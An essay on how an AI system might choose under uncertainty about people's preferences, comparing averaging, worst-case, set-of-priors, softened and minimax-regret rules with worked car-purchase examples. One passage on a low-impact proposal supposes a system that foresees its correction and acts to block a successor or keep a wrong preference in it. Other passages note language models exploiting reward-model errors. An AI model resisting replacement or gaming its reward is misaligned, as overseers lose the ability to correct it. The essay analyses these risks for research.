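Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded above and below, but Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, shows how to change the axioms to allow unbounded utility. There are good reasons to keep a bound, though. Suppose there are infinitely many candidates, where the nth has probability 1/2ⁿ and values the fast car at 3ⁿ. The car's expected utility is then infinite, and the agent can no longer tell whether a small improvement to the car is worth having. But Savage's axioms don't specify how large the bound should be, and they allow a loss of 10,000.

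### Variables the agent wrongly ignores

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Stuart Russell has described how this could go wrong in AI. A system that optimises a function of only some variables will often set the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

In Neth's model of this, happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter equally, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best achievable total is about 6.64, with both at 3.32. An agent that values only happiness raises x to about 4.25 and lets y fall to 0. If both started at 3, the total drops from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises slightly, from 4. Neth concludes that this kind of optimisation eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if some ignored feature begins above its minimum and the loss from letting it fall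 to that minimum would outweigh any gains elsewhere.

If the agent thinks beauty is equally likely to matter or not, it maximises x + 0.5y and reaches a total of about 6.47, nearly the best possible. But it preserves no beauty unless its credence that beauty matters is above 1/19, or about 5%, so at a credence of 1% it still lets beauty fall to 0. The averaging rule can therefore protect a variable that the agent probably undervalues, but only if the agent gives the right candidate enough credence.

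In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that averaging does solve the problem if the agent knows every relevant variable and is unsure only which ones matter. The post divides variables into three groups. Some may be valuable, so that more is better in rough proportion. Some may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the valuable ones count for nothing. Others may be disastrous if they become very negative, as suffering might. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the variables that really belong in each group, the true utility is

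(sum of the variables in S₁) × (1 if every variable in S₂ is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e⁻ᵛ over the variables v in S₃).

The agent doesn't know which variables belong in each of the three sets, so it averages over every way of choosing them. If 3 of 10 possibly valuable variables matter, each one counts for 0.3 of its full value. If 1 of 100 possibly necessary variables is necessary, letting one of them fall to zero reduces the value of everything in the first set by 1%. Each possibly disastrous variable keeps its exponential penalty, multiplied by the probability that it is disastrous. Averaging therefore leads the agent to avoid extremes even without an explicit instruction to be cautious.

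Armstrong then asks which mistakes this agent could make without serious harm. Getting the numbers somewhat wrong, such as using 3 in 10 when the truth is 5 in 10, only rescales part of the formula and usually does little harm. Leaving out a variable brings back the original problem. So does putting one in the wrong group, because an agent that doesn't know a variable is necessary may sacrifice it and lose everything. Correctly stated uncertainty removes the danger only if it covers both which variables matter and how they matter.

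The shape of the candidates explains much of this. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong considers a robot that earns a reward for every turn it spends on the left square under one candidate, and on the right square under another. If it thinks the first candidate is more likely and will learn nothing further, it should go left and stay there. Armstrong argues that this behaviour looks wrong only because people know something the robot doesn't, such as that rewards usually diminish. The shape also matters in the beauty example. Suppose that, if beauty matters, happiness is worthless unless y is at least 1. Keeping y at 1 lowers happiness by about 0.08, and the agent accepts this loss once its credence that beauty matters exceeds about 1.8%, compared with 5% before.

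The alignment researcher Abram Demski had objected to an earlier version of Armstrong's argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. If every candidate has the same range, only a credence above one half in the true preference guarantees that the agent will take it into account. Otherwise the agent may find an option that is excellent under all the other candidates and as bad as possible under the true one. Armstrong answered that this holds only if the true preference is roughly linear in resources, and that a preference with steep losses is better protected. Demski accepted that his objection needs further assumptions, and suggested that candidates learned from the same data might agree enough to make such extreme conflicts rare. That seems plausible for familiar options, but powerful optimisers tend to look for unfamiliar ones.

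Demski also doubts that the agent's uncertainty will be correct. *AISC team report* describes the Bayesian view that Goodhart's law is no problem for an agent with correct beliefs about how good its approximation is. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring option will tend to pick one it has overrated, and Bayes' rule corrects for this only if the prior is right. Demski would therefore check past estimates against results and correct any consistent error, though this works poorly for extreme options that the agent has rarely encountered. Neth adds that using several proxies, as some machine-learning systems do, doesn't help with a feature that every proxy omits.

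Armstrong nevertheless prefers averaging over the candidates to taking the minimum. Suppose a trillion trillion variables might be necessary, but only one of them is. An agent that maximises the minimum has to protect them all. If any of them has already fallen below zero, the agent will give up almost everything valuable for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong argues more generally that anyone with a good reason to expect the minimum to work better can use that reason to improve the average, for instance by adding a steeper penalty.

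A commenter on the post raised the case of a driver crossing a minefield laid by an enemy who anticipates the route. The driver should work out the worst arrangement of mines and choose a route at random with suitable odds, which looks much like planning for the minimum. The comparison is weak for ordinary uncertainty about preferences, because a buyer doesn't change their tastes to thwart the assistant, but it is stronger when someone is manipulating the evidence. Armstrong also grants that people may be so bad at accounting for all their preferences that the minimum would be safer in practice, but thinks the minimum's known failures make this unlikely.

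## Choosing by the worst case

An agent using the worst-case rule needs a list of candidate preferences and a common scale, but not credences. In the car example, it follows the signal no matter how likely anyone thinks v1 is.

### Wald's rule and the least favourable prior

Wald brought the rule into statistics. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he showed in a 1939 paper that testing hypotheses and estimating quantities are special cases of one decision problem, and defined Bayesian and minimax rules for it. Wald counted losses instead of utilities, so his rule minimises the largest expected loss, which is equivalent to maximising the lowest expected utility. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) treats the problem as a game in which the statistician picks a plan, an opponent picks the truth, and one player gains whatever the other loses. Wald thinks the minimax solution is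 generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

Wald proves that, under weak conditions, the worst-case plan is also a best plan for an averaging agent with a least favourable prior. A prior is least favourable if it makes the best result the agent can expect as low as possible. In the car example without a signal, the least favourable credences in v1 are those between 0.4 and 0.6, at which an averaging agent also buys the compromise.

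The least favourable prior depends on the options and the scale, not on evidence. If the designers multiply v2 by 10, the least favourable credence in v1 rises to about 0.94, although nobody has learned anything about the buyer.

### Ellsberg's urns and sets of priors

A milder version of the rule uses evidence to restrict which priors the agent considers. The usual motivation is another of Ellsberg's examples, which *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes with two urns. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the chosen colour. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

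As with the lunch orders, no single credence explains this, since black and red would each need a chance below one half in urn B. Comparing the worst possible payouts doesn't explain it either, because all four bets can pay nothing. Ellsberg (1961) notes in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that none of the familiar decision criteria fits this pattern, though the people who show it choose deliberately and consistently.

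Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider several and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If someone thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected payout of $30. A bet on urn A has an expected payout of $50 under every prior. For an agent uncertain about preferences, with C as its set of priors, the rule scores option a as

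V(a) = min over P in C of Σᵥ P(v) v(a).

If C contains a single prior, this is the averaging rule. If C contains every possible prior, it is the worst-case rule over all the candidates. Suppose C contains every credence in v1 from 0.5 to 0.9. The fast car scores 2.5 and the compromise scores 3, so the agent buys the compromise. If C runs from 0.7 to 0.95, the fast car scores 3.5 and the agent buys it. The agent buys the fast car whenever the lowest credence in C exceeds 0.6.

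Ellsberg himself proposed a rule in between. It gives a weight of ρ, the agent's confidence in its best estimate, to an option's expected utility under that estimate, and 1 − ρ to the option's lowest expected utility. In his account, people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they don't expect it. If the best estimate is a credence of 0.9 in v1 and the agent rules out no prior, the fast car scores 4.5ρ, so the agent buys it if ρ is above two thirds. Ellsberg's rule is a special case of the set-of-priors rule, and in this example the set's lowest credence in v1 is 0.9ρ.

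### The axioms that replace independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler published their final version in 1989. Like Savage, they derive their rule from conditions on choice. They keep the requirements that the agent can rank all options consistently, that its ranking has no sudden jumps, and that it never ranks an option below another that is no better in any state of the world. They change the independence axiom, which corresponds to Savage's sure-thing principle. Independence requires an agent that prefers option f to option g to also prefer a mixture of f and any third option h to the same mixture of g and h.

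The standard independence axiom requires an agent who prefers option f to option g to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option h. Certainty-independence replaces this axiom and requires the preference to hold only when h gives the same result in every state. A second axiom, uncertainty aversion, holds that if an agent is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

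The urns show why they restrict h to constants. A bet on black from urn B and a bet on red from urn B each score $30. But if the person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is one half however many black balls the urn holds, so the mixture scores $50. The standard axiom rules this out, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good bets can't be better than either. Mixing a bet with a constant doesn't hedge anything, so the weaker axiom is consistent with these scores. Gilboa and Schmeidler also think people find it easier to picture a mixture with a constant, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences when they consider one.

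By their theorem, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximises its lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its choices determine exactly one such set that is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own limits and all averages of its members.

This theorem rebuts the objection that only an averaging agent can be coherent, at least for a single choice. It helps less with choosing the set. It also assumes a single utility function and uncertainty only about the world. To apply it to preferences, designers must treat each candidate as a state of the world and an option's value under that candidate as its outcome, so they still need a common scale for comparing values across candidates.

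### Acting only when no candidate loses

The low-impact proposal behind the car example, which appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the worst-case rule to limit what an AI system does. The designers start with a list of candidate preferences. They then shift each candidate so that the expected result of shutting the system down at once is worth 0. Finally, the system adopts the plan π that maximises

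min over v of E[v(X) | O; π],

where X is the outcome and O is the information the designers have given the system about the world it is in. The system therefore prefers acting to shutting down only if it expects a gain under every candidate.

Suppose the buyer already has an old car worth 1 under both v1 and v2. The compromise is then a gain of 2 under either candidate, so the system buys it. If the old car is instead worth 2 under v1 and 4 under v2, the fast car gains 3 under v1 but loses 4 under v2. The safe car loses 2 under v1, and the compromise loses 1 under v2. No random choice among the three avoids a loss either, so the system keeps the old car. An averaging agent with a credence of 0.9 in v1 would buy the fast car and expect to gain 2.3.

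If the list contains both a preference v and its negative, −v, any action with an expected gain of 2 under v has an expected loss of 2 under −v. The best available worst-case score is therefore 0, so the system either shuts down or does something that makes no expected difference to v. A list can easily contain both, since behaviour alone can't rule out the reversed preferences that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A long list can have the same effect without exact opposites, because almost any useful action is bad under some candidate.

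Freezing is at least safe if the status quo is safe. But the guarantee covers only expected results given O. According to the proposal, the system needs all the information its designers have, since a plan that looks harmless to a system with less information may look harmful to people who know more. The designers are unlikely to manage to write all of this down. The value of the status quo is also hard to calculate, because it depends on things like how likely people are to build a safe advanced AI anyway. And the more information O contains, the less the system can learn about the true preference from later observations. The proposal offers no solution to this that keeps the guarantee.

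Commenters raised another problem. If a candidate on the list is wrong, the system might foresee that people will discover the mistake and build a successor that leaves that candidate out. The system would then have a reason to prevent the successor or to get the wrong candidate included in it. The reply was that the status quo already includes people building the successor, so the system can't make things worse than the status quo, judged by the successor's values. This reply works only if the successor's values are on the original list.

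The other problem was that a candidate with very low scores could take up all the system's effort. Setting the status quo to 0 removes differences in starting level, but not differences in how hard each candidate is to satisfy. If an hour of work can raise v1 by 1 or v2 by 0.1, a worst-case system spends ten hours on v2 for every hour on v1. One commenter suggested a rule that starts closer to a weighted sum and approaches the minimum only as the system gains resources, and another suggested a softened minimum.

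### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, thought the worst-case rule was irrational. His paper *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) reviews the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagines people using the worst-case rule to choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it.

Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Someone following the worst-case rule would therefore take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. If they followed the rule consistently, they could never cross a street. Harsanyi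 objects mainly that the rule makes behaviour depend entirely on an unfavourable possibility, no matter how small its probability. He grants that following the rule is sometimes sensible, but only when an averaging agent would do about equally well by following it.

The car example has the same feature. An agent that applies the rule to the whole list buys the compromise even if v2 has a probability of one in a million. But the objection is much weaker against a restricted set of priors. Suppose the poor job is worth 50, the excellent job 100 and death −1,000,000, and the traveller puts the chance of a crash somewhere between one in ten million and one in a million. The Chicago job's lowest expected worth is then about 99, so the traveller takes the flight. The set excludes implausible priors, so the agent guards only against those that the evidence doesn't rule out.

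Somebody still has to decide which possible preferences to include in the set, and the agent is as sensitive to that decision as an averaging agent is to its prior. Ignorance by itself doesn't lead to the worst-case rule, maximin, either. Hubin (1980) accepts that an ignorant person isn't entitled to treat all possibilities as equally likely, since that principle leads to contradictions, but points out that there are other ways to choose under ignorance besides maximin.

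Harsanyi's criticism also matters when the candidates are the preferences of different people, because the rule then ranks each option by how well the worst-off person does under it. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, though the other patient would gain far more. An assistant that allocates resources by the worst case would do the same. Restricting the set of priors wouldn't change this, because both patients certainly exist.

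### Soares's objections

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares rejects the set-of-priors version as well. His *Knightian uncertainty*, named after a term for uncertainty to which an agent can't attach probabilities, argues that the rule doesn't even provide caution. In one example, a player must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes they face.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
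| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | $10 |

Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. If the player has no probabilities for the boxes and counts each dollar equally, drawer A's lowest expected payout is $3 and drawer B's is $2. A player who follows the worst-case rule therefore picks drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. The rule protects against uncertainty about the box but doesn't limit gambles with known odds. An AI system that applied the rule to preferences would likewise guard against being wrong about what people want while taking large gambles on the facts.

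Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. Offered a sure $100 or a gamble that loses $898 one time in a thousand and otherwise pays $101, he takes the sure $100, although the gamble pays a tenth of a cent more on average. For him, the small risk of losing $898 outweighs the likely extra dollar. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the gamble, because they would already account for how bad the loss is. Likewise, if a buyer dreads an unsafe car, v2 should give the fast car a lower value.

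This is a good reply to people who adopt the worst-case rule because they dislike risk, but it doesn't explain the preferences in Ellsberg's urn experiment. Each bet there pays either $100 or nothing, so changing how much a person values $100 can't make them prefer urn A for both colours. People with that preference lack a probability for drawing each colour from the other urn, and changing their utilities doesn't provide one.

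In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match has already ended, and the agent knows only that one side was certain to win. Its credence that Anabel won should therefore be 0 or 1, but it doesn't know which. If the agent's set of credences contains both, the worst-case rule has it refuse a bet on either side, even at odds of a billion to one. This is a problem only for an agent that can't randomise, though Soares takes it as proof that the rule is broken. An agent that tosses a coin to pick a side has a one-in-two chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, so under the rule it accepts. But once the coin has landed, the agent is again betting on a named player and wants to back out.

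Soares also objects that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is arbitrary, since both are in the agent's head. An agent that always expects the worst of one kind will keep doing so however often things turn out well. He would play defensively against a real opponent and otherwise act on the probabilities. For preferences, the line is less arbitrary than he suggests, because observation can't settle how people's actions relate to their wishes the way it can settle how likely a car is to break down. Soares accepts that the rule can be a useful heuristic for people, who are overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. It could be useful for the same reasons to designers who have to estimate someone else's utilities.

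### Worst-case reasoning over incomplete models

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, defends worst-case reasoning on different grounds. An agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains other agents as complex as itself, so the true description of that world may not be among the precise hypotheses it can consider. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows incomplete hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second bit in an endless series comes from a biased coin, and leave the other bits open. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

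Kosoy assumes the worst because doing so gives a guarantee. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, and one of them is true of the world, then in the long run it gets at least the expected utility guaranteed under that hypothesis. Assuming the best about whatever a hypothesis leaves open would give no such guarantee. Critics reply that the things an agent doesn't understand are seldom as bad as the agent assumes. That is a fair point, but it shows only that the agent may usually get more than the guaranteed minimum.

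The approach also suggests a way to avoid freezing, because the agent averages over its hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Take the buyer whose old car is worth 1 under both v1 and v2. Suppose the agent gives 99% to the hypothesis that the buyer has one of these two preferences, and 1% to the hypothesis that the buyer could want anything, in which case any purchase could lose as much as 10. The compromise scores 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88, so the agent buys it. If the agent had put every conceivable preference on a single list, it would have kept the old car. This too follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a set of priors that all give the sensible candidates a total of at least 99%. The method works only if the designers can say how likely the sensible candidates are as a group.

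### Between the average and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a softened rule that ranges from averaging to the worst case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score highly on a learned reward model. The language model can exploit errors in the reward model, so the researchers want to lower a response's score when its reward is uncertain.

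They imagine an adversary who replaces the agent's credences P with worse ones, Q, but pays a price for moving away from P. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. Applied to candidate preferences, the score of option a is

S(a) = min over Q of [Σᵥ Q(v) v(a) + β Σᵥ Q(v) log(Q(v)/P(v))].

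To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to each Q(v), while keeping the total of the credences at 1. At the minimum, v(a) + β(log Q(v) − log P(v) + 1) must be the same for every candidate, so

Q(v) = P(v) e^(−v(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σᵥ P(v) e^(−v(a)/β).

The adversary thus shifts credence towards the candidates under which the option does badly. Substituting this Q into the price gives −Σᵥ Q(v) v(a) − β log Z. The first part cancels the expected utility under Q, which leaves

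S(a) = −β log Z = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the option's uncertain worth, v(a). When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and the score is the average. As β approaches zero, moving becomes free and the score approaches the lowest value under any candidate with a positive probability.

For an agent with a credence of 0.9 in v1, the fast car scores as follows.

| β | Adversary's credence in v1 | Score of the fast car |
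|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 3.50 |
| 1.47 | 0.23 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.24 |
| Near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The compromise is worth 3 under both candidates, so it scores 3 whatever β is. The agent therefore switches from the fast car to the compromise when β falls below about 1.47.

The softened rule meets Harsanyi's objection, because an unlikely candidate loses its influence as its probability shrinks. Even at a β of 1, the fast car scores 4.86 if the agent's credence in v1 is 0.999. But the rule needs a prior, so it can't help an agent that adopted the worst-case rule for lack of one. The softened rule is closer to Soares's position than to Wald's. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the options, so the agent ranks them by the average of −e^(−v(a)/β). This is averaging with a utility scale on which losses count for more than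 gains.

The rule keeps some of the minimum's sensitivity to the zero point. Lowering every value in v2 by 10 has the same effect on the agent's choice as multiplying the odds of v2 by e^(10/β), which is about 148 when β is 2. The designers also have to choose β in the same units as the utilities. Hahami and colleagues suggest reusing the strength of RLHF's existing penalty for departing from the original language model, though they say the two need not be equal.

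If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues recommend this formula as a default when there are only a few reward models to compare, since a small sample gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. The formula fits the fast car badly, because a distribution with a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing is far from a normal one. An agent using it keeps buying the fast car until β falls to 0.75, about half the correct threshold. When β is below 0.25, the formula gives the car a negative score, although the car is worth at least 0 under both candidates.

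According to Hahami and colleagues, the plain minimum suits cases where the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. They also derive a rule with the signs reversed, β log E[e^(r/β)], by treating the reward as evidence about which responses are best and averaging over the uncertainty. This rule raises the score of uncertain options, so at β = 2 the fast car scores 4.81, above its average of 4.5. They prefer the pessimistic rule because a system trained to maximise a learned reward tends to find the responses that the reward model overrates.

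## Choosing by the largest regret

The worst-case rule compares an option's value under one candidate preference with another option's value under a different one. That is why lowering every value in v2 by 10 changed which car the agent bought. Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1951, compares options only within a candidate. Let M be the menu, the set of options open to the agent. The regret of option a under candidate v is

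R(a, v) = [max over b in M of v(b)] − v(a),

and the agent chooses the option whose largest regret, max over v of R(a, v), is smallest. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, state the rule for a system that acts for a user and knows only that the user's utility function lies in some set. They imagine an adversary who picks the function from that set under which the system's decision falls furthest short of the best one.

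### When one candidate makes everything bad

Suppose the car buyer may not want a car at all. Call this candidate v3.

| Option | v1 | v2 | v3 | Lowest worth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (fast) | 5 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 5 |
| x2 (safe) | 0 | 5 | −9 | −9 | 5 |
| x3 (compromise) | 3 | 3 | −10 | −10 | 2 |

A worst-case agent buys the safe car. Compared with buying the compromise, this gains 1 under v3 but loses 3 under v1, and the agent ignores that loss. v3 matters little to a regret agent because no choice of car can lose more than 1 under v3, so the agent buys the compromise.

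Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin, which is that the rule depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They also find that the standard axioms for maximin support it only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, as v3 is here, an agent can ignore those states and still satisfy the axioms.

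Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, recounts Savage's related complaint that a worst-case agent may ignore even extensive information. In the version of the car example with v2 lowered by 10, if the signal is right 99 times in 100, following it yields an expected −5.05 under v2, while always buying the safe car yields −5, so the worst-case agent ignores the signal. A regret agent follows it even when it is right only three times in four, because that reduces its largest expected regret from 2 to 1.25.

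According to Sadler, Parmigiani later suggested that minimax regret has the same flaw. The flaw appears if we add to the original v1 and v2 a candidate that values the compromise at 10 and the other cars at 0, and under which both signals are equally likely. Following the signal now has a regret of 10 under the new candidate, while always buying the compromise has a largest regret of 2. An agent that doesn't randomise therefore ignores the signal, however well it separates v1 from v2 and however improbable the new candidate is. Minimax regret stops a candidate from determining the choice just because its values are low, but a candidate whose values differ widely between the options can still determine it.

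### Dependence on the menu

With only v1 and v2 under consideration again, suppose the dealer adds a racing car, x4, worth 10 under v1 and −10 under v2. The best value available under v1 rises from 5 to 10, so every other car's regret under v1 rises by 5.

| Option | Regret under v1 | Regret under v2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
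| x3 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| x4 | 0 | 15 | 15 | – |

The agent switches from the compromise to the fast car, although it would not buy the racing car. Letting the agent randomise makes no difference, because no mixture of the four cars has a largest expected regret below 5.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The agent picks x1 from the four cars but x3 when x4 is removed. The other two rules satisfy the condition because they score each option separately. A worst-case agent ignores the racing car, while an averaging agent buys the racing car if the agent's credence in v1 is above two thirds and otherwise chooses as it did before.

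The agent already knew from v1 and v2 how much a buyer who loves speed would value it, and the dealer has said nothing new about which of the two is true. So the switch can't be defended on the grounds that the racing car reveals how much such a buyer stands to lose. A dealer who wanted to sell the fast car could park a racing car beside it. Similarly, if an AI system includes actions its designers have forbidden when it calculates regret, those actions can change which permitted action it takes.

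Comparing options two at a time can even make the agent's choices circular. Suppose there are three cars, A, B and C, and three candidates. The first values them at 2, 0 and 1, the second at 1, 2 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 2. Offered A or B, the agent takes A, because the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B. By the same reasoning, it takes B over C and C over A.

The dependence has a limit, because adding options that are never strictly the best in any state does not change how the rule ranks the others. Halpern and Leung (2018) state this property as an axiom in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. The useless fourth car that changed the result under equal-range scaling, worth −20 under v1 and 0 under v2, would therefore not change a regret agent's ranking of the other three.

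### What the axioms trade

*Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for an agent that anticipates regret and accepts this dependence. As a special case, it derives a version of Savage's rule that uses a set of priors. The agent computes an option's expected regret under each prior and judges the option by the largest. If the set contains every possible prior, this is Savage's original rule. If it contains only one, the agent ranks options as an averaging agent would, because the best available value is the same for every option.

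*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings several such models into one framework. Stoye treats violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity, which roughly means that the agent has no single probability distribution it trusts.

In Halpern and Leung's restatement of Stoye's result, the agent satisfies, on each menu, the conditions that Gilboa and Schmeidler kept from Savage, along with their uncertainty aversion axiom. The agent's ranking of options with certain results does not depend on the menu. Most importantly, the agent satisfies the full independence axiom, provided the whole menu changes together. If the agent prefers f to g, mixing every option on the menu with a third option h, in the same proportions, preserves that preference. This is because h adds the same amount to the best available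 option as to the chosen one, so it cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other.

Another axiom applies to menus that offer the same set of outcomes in every state. If the agent is indifferent on such a menu between f and an option with a certain result, it must also be indifferent between f and any mixture of the two. Together, these axioms characterise minimax regret with a set of priors. Adding a symmetry axiom, which roughly requires the agent not to treat any state as more likely than another, gives Savage's rule.

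Averaging satisfies both conditions, but neither cautious rule does. Irrelevant options don't affect maximin, but it satisfies independence only when h's result is certain. Minimax regret satisfies independence in full, but irrelevant options can affect it.

Regret therefore does not explain the choices in Ellsberg's examples. In the earlier example, the assistant orders vegetables rather than fish, then reverses its choice when the caterer adds a meat dish to both orders. A regret agent never makes that reversal, because the meat adds the same amount to the value of each order and leaves the difference between them unchanged. This is a reason to reject the rule for anyone who thinks the reversal is reasonable, but a reason to favour it for anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle.

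### Regret in a task with many steps

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply minimax regret to Markov decision processes, the standard model of tasks in which every action earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state. The probabilities of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and action. Regan and Boutilier assume that the designers know these probabilities but have only an upper and a lower bound on r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

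Their calculation represents a policy, which says what to do in each state, by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent will take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's total value is then the sum of f(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, or r·f for short. If 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that fit the bounds, the smallest achievable largest regret is

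MMR(𝓡) = min over f, max over r in 𝓡, max over g of (r·g − r·f).

The agent picks a policy f, and the adversary replies with a reward function r and the policy g that is best under it. When the designers bound each reward separately, the adversary sets the reward to its upper bound wherever g goes more often than f, and to its lower bound wherever f goes more often than g.

A programmer can solve many sequential problems by working backwards one step at a time, but that doesn't work here. It would let the adversary choose a different reward function at each step, although the user has only one. Regan and Boutilier instead build up a list of the adversary's replies:

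1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the replies listed so far.
2. Find the adversary's best reply to that policy, out of all the rewards in 𝓡.
3. If the reply causes no more regret than step 1 allowed for, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and go back to step 1.

In the original car example, the loop might start with the fast car. The adversary replies with v2 and the safe car, which gives a regret of 5. The safe car is the best choice against that single reply, but the adversary then replies with v1 and the fast car, which again gives a regret of 5. Against both replies, the best choice is the compromise. No reply to it causes a regret above 2, so the loop stops.

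Step 1 is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. Step 2 is much slower because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier therefore also tried letting those variables take fractional values. The average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10%, but with this change the loop is no longer certain to converge.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

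The calculation also shows which questions are worth asking the user. A question takes the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the gap. The program can pose this as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so the user does not need to think in numbers.

One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest gap. Regan and Boutilier's alternative is to multiply each gap by how often the agent's policy f, or the adversary's policy g, visits that state and action, and to ask about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the current regret, so the program doesn't ask about it.

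They tested both strategies on 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. They drew the true rewards and the initial bounds at random, and simulated a user who answered every question correctly. They paired each strategy with a minimax regret agent and with a maximin agent.

The regret agent with the second strategy reached a largest regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward. Its policy was close to the best after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions proved it. By the end, the gaps still had 67.8% of their original total width. With the widest-gap strategy, the regret agent narrowed them to 15.6% but reduced its regret more slowly. Because it had asked more useful questions, the regret agent with the second strategy also had a better guaranteed value than either maximin agent except in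 the earliest stages, even though maximin tries to maximise that value.

A second test involved dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. This task has 90 states and ten actions, giving 900 combinations. Largest regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret agent asked about 12% of the combinations, compared with just over 68% for a maximin agent with the same strategy for choosing questions.

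The method chose its questions well, but both tests were small and the simulated user never made a mistake. One wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. They also compare their method only with maximin. An averaging agent that chose the questions with the highest expected benefit would have been a stronger baseline.

### What replaced the method

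Computing minimax regret exactly is NP-hard for tasks with uncertain rewards, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) speed up one part of the computation by orders of magnitude. They list the policies that are best under some permitted reward function, and find new ones by moving between neighbouring regions of reward space. The adversary never needs a policy outside this list, but the list can be very long.

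Work since Regan and Boutilier presented their method in 2009 has changed both the questions and how they are chosen. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare two sets of results for a whole transplant system, which might differ in deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. The first phase of their method quickly rules out weights on these objectives that conflict with the answers. If the answers contain no errors, the expected number of questions in the second phase stays within a bound calculated in advance. Participants answered about 40 questions each. Judged by the utility function derived from their answers, the optimised policy achieved 95% of the best value possible in hindsight, against 66% for current US policy.

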